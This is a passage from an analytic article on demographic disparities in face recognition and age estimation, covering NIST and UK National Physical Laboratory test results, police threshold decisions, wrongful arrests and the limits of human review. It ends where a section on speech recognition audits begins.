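In 2014, the most accurate algorithm in NIST's test had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. In 2024, NIST tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million photos, including mugshots, border photos and immigration portraits, according to ID Tech Wire's *No clear winner in NIST age estimation assessment*. On the visa photos used in both studies, the error had fallen to 3.1 years. NIST found that errors were almost always larger for female faces. Region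 of birth, age and image quality also affected the results, and an algorithm that did well on some groups could do poorly on others.

A later NIST update showed smaller gaps among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Innovatrics reduced its mean error for both men and women from East Africa to below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST starts marking results in yellow. Cognitec also reduced its error for East African women.

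Average error does not show who passes an age check. Suppose an algorithm's estimates are three years too high for one group and three years too low for another. With a cutoff of 18, a 16-year-old in the first group would pass and a 20-year-old in the second would fail, although the mean absolute error is the same for both groups. NIST therefore also reports false positives (people below the cutoff whom the algorithm places at or above it) and false negatives (people above the cutoff whom it places below it).

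Many sellers set the cutoff well above the legal age. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, for example, staff ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification. In the update that Biometric Update covered, an algorithm from the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate for this use, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point. A higher cutoff lets fewer minors through but makes more young adults prove their age. Members of a group whose ages the software underestimates will have to prove their age more often.

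Entrust's Onfido algorithm had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. These were the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded in the test, but the algorithm still wrongly judged men too young about twice as often as women. This disparity is in the opposite direction from the 2024 finding about female faces, but the two results measure different things. An algorithm that tends to overestimate women's ages could make larger errors on women overall while turning fewer of them away. It would also let more underage girls through, so the false negative rates alone do not show which sex the algorithm works better for.

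The best algorithm also depends on the use. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (September 2026) reported that the rankings changed with the demographic groups, image resolution, age cutoff and weight given to different ages.

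## Why error rates differ between groups

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the gaps they measured in 2019. A gap could arise when a camera records the face, when software tries to detect it, when a neural network turns it into numbers, or when the system compares a score with a threshold to produce an answer. To isolate a cause, a researcher has to change one thing, such as the brightness of a photo or the makeup of the training data, and measure the errors again.

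### Exposure

Police take mugshots under roughly constant lighting, which suits some faces better than others. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured skin brightness in 127,319 mugshots on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. Most underexposed photos showed Black people, and most overexposed ones showed white people.

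The researchers then compared photos of different people, using a threshold that gave white men a false positive rate of one in 10,000. With the open-source algorithm ArcFace, pairs of strongly overexposed photos of white men had 2.7 times the false positive rate of pairs with medium brightness. For Black women, pairs of underexposed photos had 1.5 times the rate of pairs with medium brightness. Faces that are too dark or too bright show less detail, so there is less to tell one person from another.

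But exposure explains little of the false positive gap between these groups. Among pairs of photos with medium brightness, ArcFace wrongly matched about one in 300 pairs of Black women and one in 10,400 pairs of white men, a 34-fold difference. A commercial algorithm had its highest false positive rate for white women and its lowest for Black men. Both algorithms were tested on the same photos, so the photos can't account for that difference between them.

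Exposure may matter more for pairs of photos of the same person. White women's same-person pairs in this mugshot collection scored lower than Black women's. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, measured the distance between the two groups' scores with a statistic called d′:

d′ = |mean of A − mean of B| ÷ √((variance of A + variance of B) ÷ 2)

Keeping only the 1,000 pairs in each group whose two photos were closest in brightness reduced d′ by 46.8%. Keeping only pairs with varied brightness across the face, which excluded many washed-out photos of white women, reduced it by 57.6%. Average scores rose for both groups.

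These figures describe scores rather than errors, and the researchers selected existing photos instead of taking new ones. Photos with the same brightness may also have been taken closer together in time, so the person would have aged less between them. The study therefore supports better lighting as a remedy but does not show how much it would help.

### Face detection

Every detector in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) did worse on people with darker skin, and the gap was largest among the young. Dim light does not seem to explain the gap. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, the error score on distorted photos rose from 7.8% in bright surroundings to 12.5% in dim ones, but the odds of an error for darker-skinned people, relative to lighter-skinned people, fell from 1.09 to 1.03. Neither study changed skin tone alone, so the cause of the gap remains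 open.

### Changing only the skin tone

Gender Shades could not determine whether skin color caused the errors it found. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a near-copy of the parliamentary benchmark. The researchers lightened or darkened the skin in each photo, left everything else unchanged, and ran the photos through IBM's updated classifier. Most of them worked for IBM, which had an interest in the result.

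Lightening the skin in photos of 212 darker-skinned women changed few gender labels. Shifting the brightness of all skin pixels by the same amount corrected the labels of 5 women. A more realistic method, which matched the skin to that of other people in the photos, corrected 9. Darkening the skin in photos of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second.

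Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect. "Minor" might be more accurate, because lightening the skin in the photos corrected roughly 15% to 25% of the classifier's approximately 35 errors on darker-skinned women. Editing a finished photo can't restore detail that the camera failed to record, so the experiment does not rule out underexposure as a cause.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion with computer-generated faces. The researchers, who worked mainly at Amazon, produced grids of images in which one trait, such as skin tone or hair length, changed while the others stayed nearly constant, and asked people to label the images. They also trained two gender classifiers. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, these classifiers had the same kind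 of skin-color gap as the commercial ones. On the generated faces, gender, age, hair length and facial hair affected the errors, but skin color did not.

The image generator had learned mostly from photos of white people, so the dark-skinned faces it generated may keep facial features more common among white people. The test could therefore miss errors linked to facial structure.

The two studies' findings on hair seem to conflict. In Muthukumar and colleagues' test, IBM's classifier correctly labeled 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%, compared with 46%), but equalizing those shares would raise the classifier's accuracy on darker-skinned women by only about 4 percentage points. When the researchers cropped out the hair and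 used other classifiers, the accuracy gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was still 14 to 20 points.

These results are compatible with Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding, because hair length can influence a classifier when hair is visible, and other features produce a gap even without it. Muthukumar and colleagues suspected that lips, eyes and cheeks contribute to the gap, partly because a classifier trained on celebrity photos used them, along with make-up, to label a face female. They did not change those features one at a time, so this explanation is less certain than their result for skin tone.

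Skin tone does not appear to drive false positives in face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews two experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues on mugshots of Black men. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the pairs of different men that scored as most similar than in average pairs. Skin-tone ratings were almost the same in both groups of pairs, even after the researchers corrected the photos' color. The experiments covered only one group of men, but comparing Black with white people would have made it hard to separate the effect of skin tone from those of facial structure and hairstyle.

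### Hair, make-up and visible face area

Face recognition systems often produce more false negatives for women than for men, and hairstyles explain much of this difference. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that the face typically filled 25% to 45% of the image in women's mugshots and 45% to 70% in men's. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their faces were smaller on average.

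To remove this difference, the researchers blacked out the area that was rarely visible in women's photos. They then paired each photo of a woman with the photo of a man that showed the most similar part of the face. In mugshots of both Black and white people, women's false negative rate fell to the men's level or slightly below it. Balancing the use of make-up improved white women's results further. Among photos of Asian celebrities collected from the web, the two steps narrowed the gap but did not close it.

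The recognition software had not changed. One of the algorithms was trained on far more men than women, yet its false negative gap in mugshots disappeared in a better-matched test, so imbalanced training data can't have been the main reason for that gap.

False positives remained more common among women. Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike, because the software's numerical descriptions of women were closer together than those of men. But they measured similarity with the same software whose errors they were trying to explain. The pattern reversed slightly in the photos of Asian celebrities when the researchers switched to an algorithm trained on equal numbers of women and men, which suggests that the similarity doesn't come entirely from the faces.

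Later work from the same group, *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022), found that the gender gap largely disappeared after balancing how hair covered the face. The paper also notes that beards and mustaches make men look more different from one another, which would reduce men's false positives. The 2023 review tested face width, face height and the ratio between them, and found that none explained the gap. These simple measurements can't rule out subtler differences in face shape, but the hair explanation has better experimental support.

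### What balanced training data does

Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested whether algorithms work better on faces from their developers' region. They combined the scores of five East Asian algorithms, and did the same for eight Western ones. At the low false positive rates required for security systems, the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces than on white faces, while the Western combination was more accurate on white faces.

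A second test used 80 pairs matched for age and sex and measured accuracy across all thresholds. This time both combinations were more accurate on white faces, the Western one by a much larger margin. The local advantage therefore depends partly on the threshold and the test photos. The developers' training data is a likely explanation, and NIST's later results for Chinese algorithms support it, but nobody had tested it by changing only the training data.

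In an experiment described in the 2023 review, Albiero and two colleagues trained the same type of network on five sets of photos, each with the same number of people and images but a different share of women. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs each network failed to match at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

| Women in training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
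|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 0.19% | 2.12% |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 5.21% | 1.65% |

Women's results were worst when the training data included no women. Raising women's share from zero to 50% halved the false negative rate for white women, but their rate was still more than three times that of white men. The gap between women and men was smallest when women made up 75% of the data, but for white people, most of the narrowing between 50% and 75% came from worse results for men.

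Balancing a dataset by removing photos can also raise error rates. In one study, researchers removed men from a set of 59,563 men and 22,499 women until the numbers were equal. With a modern training method, the false negative rate for white women then rose from 0.61% to 0.91%. With an older method, it fell from 16.9% to 11.6%.

Training on equal numbers of faces from each racial group may not give the most even accuracy either. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), a training set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of three other groups gave more even accuracy than one with 25% from each group. If a network needs more examples to learn one group's distinguishing features, it will be less accurate on that group when all groups have equal shares.

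### Why the two kinds of error have different causes

A false negative occurs when two photos of the same person produce descriptions too different to match. Aging, a change in lighting, a turned head or hair across the face can cause this. Better photos remove many of these differences, so false negatives depend mostly on image quality.

A false positive occurs when two people's descriptions are too similar. Many networks compare them with a measure called cosine similarity:

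similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists of numbers, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. Training adjusts the network until photos of different people in the training data score low. If that data includes few West African women, learning the features that distinguish them barely improves the network's performance in training, and it may give many of them similar lists. A sharper photo does not solve this problem. In the extreme case of identical twins, Grother and colleagues found false positives at every practical threshold.

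The exposure results showed that the division is not strict. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that blurred or low-resolution probe images can greatly increase false positives in searches. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), sunglasses reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the image to 37 by 37 pixels. When the probe images had both sunglasses and blur, the top candidate was a false match for 4.5% of white women's images.

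Similar faces can also cause false negatives in a search. Grother and colleagues suggest that other Black women in a mugshot gallery sometimes score higher than the right woman, so she is not ranked first. The number of these similar faces depends on the gallery's size and makeup. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that using a single threshold for all groups can turn differences in their scores into unequal error rates.

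### Remedies and their costs

Of the possible remedies, better photography has the fewest drawbacks. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person, and Grother and colleagues recommend cameras that find the face and set the exposure based on it. In Pangelinan and colleagues' study, selecting better-lit pairs raised scores for both groups, with no sign of a trade-off. Better photography will do less to reduce false positives, though, and investigators can't retake a surveillance image. Automatic quality checks can also introduce a gap between groups. Grother and colleagues cite a passport checker that rejected an Asian man's photo in 2016 because it classified his eyes as closed.

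More varied training data addresses both kinds of error, and adding photos is safer than discarding them. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because developers must either persuade more people from underrepresented groups to provide photos or use photos without asking, as IBM did for Diversity in Faces.

Developers can also change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. A simple version is

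objective = average error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Other methods change how far apart the network must place different people. RamFace, which *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites, adapts this margin to race. Such training usually needs group labels for the photos, which are sensitive data, but the finished system need not ask users for their race.

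Independent tests provide little evidence about the effect of changing the objective. Grother and colleagues cite a 2018 Idemia presentation both as an example of this approach and as the company's account of how it removed the false positive gap from its identification software. NIST did not test the same software with and without the change, so its results can't show how much the change contributed.

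In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) treat a network's descriptions of one person's photos as a cluster on the surface of a sphere. They found that the density of these clusters varies with demographic traits. The same distance between two photos can therefore be normal for a person with a loose cluster but suggest a different person when the cluster is tight. They report that earlier methods of reducing bias often lower accuracy. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged and accounts for density when comparing faces, which consistently reduced racial bias in several strong recognition models and preserved their accuracy. Two of the four researchers work at VisionLabs, a face recognition company, so an independent test would be valuable.

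An operator who can't change the software can still raise the threshold. Grother and colleagues describe a system that meets its target of one false positive in 5,000 comparisons for one group but has five times that rate for another. A higher threshold can bring the second group down to the target, but both groups will then have more false negatives. The operator might reasonably accept the original gap if the second group rarely uses the system, such as elderly people at a nightclub.

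Separate thresholds would avoid penalizing the first group, but the system would have to know each person's group, perhaps from a code in a passport. Grother and colleagues reject the idea partly because criminals would seek out stolen passports from countries with low thresholds. The operator would also have to test every group and store sensitive information about its users. The legal risk is greater than with the other remedies, because the system would openly treat people differently by race or sex.

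If a system requires an iris match as well as a face match, a similar-looking stranger will usually fail. Grother and colleagues cite a 2019 Department of Homeland Security study in which iris recognition produced no more false positives among people of the same sex, age and race than among people who differed in those traits. But legitimate users must also pass both checks. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of them independently, the combination rejects about 2%. The operator also has to collect a second biometric from everyone, and iris scans are difficult and expensive at the distances typical of surveillance.

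## Police searches, operators and wrongful arrests

As a safeguard, a police officer looks at each match the software suggests before anyone acts on it. British police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, takes these figures from a November 2026 inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The figures do not show how many of the suggested matches were correct.

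### The database and its operators

The Police National Database pools records from the 43 forces of England and Wales and several other agencies, including Police Scotland. Its gallery contains about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Police take these images when they detain someone, so the gallery can include people who have never been convicted of a crime.

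An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe image, which may come from a security camera, a doorbell or social media. Software from Cognitec returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator compares them with the probe by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again and looks for other evidence. The Home Office classes a match as intelligence, which can guide an investigation but does not prove who someone is.

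Two settings control the list: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, if police apply one.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. Their photos included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies.

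The gallery had about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each sex within each of the three main ethnic groups. Because the groups were similar in size, none could have more false positives just by making up more of the gallery, as can happen in a real police search.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photos it had left out of the gallery, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table shows the share of searches that produced each result.

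| Threshold | Correct match returned | False positive, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

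At a threshold of 0.80, the figure for Black volunteers combines a rate of 9.9% for women with a rate of 0.4% for men. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

False positives also varied with age. At the same threshold, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. NIST's verification tests had found more false positives among the oldest adults than among the middle-aged. Older volunteers had fewer potential lookalikes in the laboratory's gallery, where only about a quarter of the custody photos showed people over 40, but that can hardly explain a gap of about fiftyfold.

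A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photos. Compared with 0.80, it eliminated more than 90% of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points.

At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappeared, but a gap between racial groups appeared in the rate of correct matches. The software returned the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. For Black men, the figure was 83.0%. A missed match may help a guilty person, but it can also leave a victim's case unsolved. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and a missed match can leave them unidentified.

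The evidence for the Black–white gap in correct matches is weaker than the evidence for the gap in false positives between white volunteers and the other two groups, which had a *p*-value below 0.001. The gap in correct matches had a *p*-value of 0.033, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The laboratory made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and this result would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

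### Who bears a false match

The 9.9% rate is for searches for Black women who were not in the gallery. A false match directly affects someone in the gallery who looks like the woman in the probe image, not the woman herself. That person may become a suspect, and police have still not identified the woman they searched for.

The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared on the lists. Most wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the results depend on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated the results as if the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. The next table compares each group's share of those arrests, calculated from the laboratory's figures, with its share of the wrong candidates at the top of the list.

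| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69.2% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13.3% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |

Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. The test gallery had equal-sized groups, which explains some of these differences. If a real gallery held more white men, more of them could be matched by mistake, so these percentages do not describe the actual database.

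The threshold made the lists more unequal but also much shorter. With the arrest-based mix, only 13% of searches for a person not in the database returned anyone at a threshold of 0.70, compared with all searches when there was no threshold. Removing the threshold would spread wrong matches more evenly, but only by producing far more of them.

The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. When the laboratory gave every group an equal share of the probe images, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates, compared with 9% under the arrest-based mix. The algorithm still matters because it determines how often each search goes wrong, while police decisions determine how many searches each group's lookalikes are exposed to.

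### What 401 volunteers leave uncertain

The 9.9% rate comes from nearly 600 searches using photos of 60 Black women. Because the searches used several photos of each woman, they provide only about as much information as 130 independent searches, judging by the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%.

The rate for white volunteers is even less certain, at 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. One would expect a standard error equal to the rate if all the false positives came from a single volunteer.

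The most striking figure in press coverage comes from *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, in which Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. At a setting of 0.80, the rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The ratio is much less reliable than the absolute gap of nearly 10 percentage points, because one more white woman with a close lookalike in the gallery could have halved the ratio.

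The ratio also depends on the threshold. It fell to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, while the absolute gap grew to 35 and then 57 percentage points. Judged by the ratio, the software looks least fair at 0.80, but at 0.70 it returned a wrong candidate in most searches for Black women.

The volunteers' photos were also better than many that police have to use. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and blurred pictures had to be retaken. A security camera image of a distant person may have far less detail, and the laboratory cautions that poorer images may need a different threshold.

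The size of the gallery is another reason not to treat 0.90 as safe. The Police National Database has about 105 times as many images as the test gallery. A true false positive rate of 0.05% could fairly easily produce no errors in the test's 3,914 searches. Under the formula for independent comparisons, that rate would rise to about 5% in the full database. Cognitec's algorithm may not follow that formula, but only a test on a much larger gallery could show whether it does.

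### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 (Jones (2026), in *Police*). Wilding and Boffey used police documents to reconstruct what happened next. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

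The higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, it greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

That was a good reason to reverse the change only if enough of the lost matches were correct. On the laboratory's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the software behaved similarly on police images, most of the lost matches were false, and investigators were better off without them. But correct matches score lower when the probe image is poor, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches too.

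The 56% and 14% figures cannot settle this because they count all possible matches, whether right or wrong. Police could have rerun searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counted how often each threshold returned the person later shown to be the suspect. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Victims also have rights, so the argument depends on how many correct matches are at stake.

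The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches for someone in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was roughly 10% or more. The Home Office, however, described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

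Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called the delay disappointing because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police. The test results became public on December 4.

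### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, one of the developers whose identification software showed no detectable false positive gap in NIST's 2019 study. The National Physical Laboratory tested the new algorithm too. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm can achieve high accuracy at settings with no significant demographic variation, but gives no error rates.

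A finding of "no significant variation" does not show that error rates are equal, because a real difference can fail a significance test if errors are rare and there are few volunteers. Cognitec's false positive rates also had no significant differences at 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for Black men. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if its differences are not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass if the test is smaller.

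To show that the new algorithm is better, the Home Office would need to publish both algorithms' false positive rates for each group at settings where they find the same share of correct matches. It would be useful to compare them at about 99% of correct matches found, where Cognitec's false positive rate for Black women was 9.9%.

In December 2025, the Home Office said it would test Idemia's algorithm in operation early in 2026, and that police would keep using Cognitec's until the replacement was ready. In November 2026, the inspectorate still found a higher risk of wrong matches for people from ethnic minorities.

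### Live cameras put passersby at risk

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people in a public place and compare their faces with a watchlist. A false alert affects the passerby being scanned, rather than someone in the gallery, as a false match in the Police National Database would.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified a passerby, Shaun Thompson, who is an anti-knife-crime activist in London. Thompson says that officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. They did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would leave out his case. He took the force to court.

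The Metropolitan Police reported a much better result from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with one false alert from almost half a million scanned faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that outsiders could not check this because the force had not released its full evaluation.

Even if the count is right, it provides almost no evidence about bias, because when there is only one false alert, one group will always have 100% of the errors. Comparing groups would require many more errors, or staged tests with volunteers, as well as the number of people from each group who walked past. The police also need to know how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

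Essex Police paused live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics, observed at recent deployments that practice varies between forces (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). A good result in Croydon therefore cannot be assumed to hold nationwide. The government plans to introduce common rules through a new legal framework (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026)).

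### From a false match to an arrest

The best-known wrongful arrests come from the United States. In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Michigan State Police compared a still from the store's security video with a gallery that included driver's license photos, and the software suggested an old photo of Robert Williams. The result came with a warning that it was an investigative lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest.

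Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a lineup with five others and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the store during the theft. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows from one.

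The settlement addressed the weak point in the investigation, which was that the lineup repeated the software's error instead of checking it. The software had chosen the suspect because he looked like the man in the video. The contractor was then asked to find that man in the lineup, and naturally chose the person who looked most like him.

New York police made a similar mistake with Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case. They were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan in February 2025. A face recognition search produced several candidates, including Williams, and the woman picked his photo from a lineup. Police arrested him in April.

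The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes Williams as saying that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Face recognition software does not measure height, and the woman chose from photographs of faces. An officer who compared the two heights would have had a strong reason to doubt the match. Prosecutors dropped the charge that summer.

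The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025, before Trevis Williams's arrest. Most of the people arrested were Black. This is consistent with the higher false positive rates NIST measured for African Americans, but it does not prove the software caused the disparity, because Black people may also be overrepresented among the suspects police search for and in the mugshot galleries.

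The count also can't give an error rate, because US police have no national record of how many arrests follow a face search. Eight wrongful arrests would be 0.8% of 1,000 such arrests, but 0.0008% of a million. Eight is a minimum, because it includes only people whose cases reached a court or a reporter, and someone who never learns that software suggested their name can't report the mistake.

Britain has a national count of searches but no reliable count of the people they harmed, and nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database as of November 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), whose members oversee police forces, also knew of no individual case of harm, but said this was "more by luck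 than design".

### What human review can remove

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is that software never makes the decision. Jones told Parliament that a trained user and an investigating officer must both assess every potential match. Their review presumably stops many wrong matches, since an officer can see at once that some candidates are the wrong age or build. But the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so its results cannot show how much of the bias this review removes.

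Even good reviewers may not reduce the relative gap between groups. Suppose operators reject 90% of wrong candidates in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the share of searches that end in a wrong match would fall from 9.9% to 0.99% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. The absolute gap would shrink to about one percentage point, a large improvement, but the rate for Black women would still be 99 times the rate for white women. To bring both rates to 0.01%, operators would have to reject 99.9% of the wrong candidates in searches for Black women.

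Operators may do worse for some groups than for others. People tend to recognize faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. If white operators rejected only 80% of the wrong candidates in searches for Black women, but still 90% in searches for white women, human review would reduce wrong matches for both groups but widen the ratio between them from 99 to nearly 200.

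The operator's task is also harder than comparing two random strangers. The software has picked the most similar faces from a gallery of millions, so a wrong candidate is likely to look very much like the person in the image. The operator can't use details that the camera didn't record to tell the two apart.

Operators' experience with one group can mislead them about another. If the person is in the gallery in 100 of 1,000 searches for each group, the laboratory's rates at 0.80 imply that about 99 searches would return the right person for white women and for Black women alike. About 89 searches for Black women would return only wrong candidates, compared with about one for white women. An operator who had learned from searches for white women that a match is nearly always right would be wrong almost half the time when trusting matches for Black women.

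A second reviewer helps only if they judge the match independently. If two officers each let through 10% of wrong matches, 1% will get past both when they judge independently, but 10% still will if the second officer assumes the first was right. People often give too much weight to a computer's suggestion (automation bias), and an investigating officer receives both the software's suggestion and a colleague's endorsement of it.

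The inspectorate found evidence of this in British police forces. CaraComp reports that, in some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match and made too few other checks. This contradicts the assurance that officers always look for other evidence before they act, though it does not show how often human review fails.

Data protection audits by the Information Commissioner's Office found better compliance for live cameras than for searches of stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The office told forces to improve staff training, senior oversight, record keeping and their checks for bias. Searches of stored images, the larger program, therefore had weaker controls, even though the Home Office relies on their operators as the safeguard.

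Human review would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could give operators real candidate lists with known answers, including many that don't contain the right person, and count how often they accept a wrong face from each demographic group. They could also hide the similarity scores from some operators to see how much the scores influence their decisions.

Police forces could also learn from their ordinary searches if they recorded which candidate an officer accepted, what other evidence supported the match and whether the match later proved wrong. The inspectorate found that police did not always log their searches. Someone could therefore become a suspect with no record of why, and a wrongful arrest would be harder to trace back to the search that led to it.

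## Speech recognition and medical algorithms

Software that doesn't process faces can also have performance gaps. Speech recognition, for example, makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. A widely used medical algorithm had a different problem: it predicted the wrong outcome, although its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

### Counting wrong words

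To test speech recognition, an auditor compares the software's transcript with one made by a person. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said.

If a patient says "my mother had a stroke that year" and the software writes "my brother had stroke in that year", it has replaced "mother", left out "a" and added "in". Dividing these three errors by the seven words spoken gives a word error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100%, because software can add any number of words. It also counts every error equally, although leaving out "a" does no harm and changing "mother" to "brother" would put a false family history in a medical record.

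### The 2020 audit of five companies

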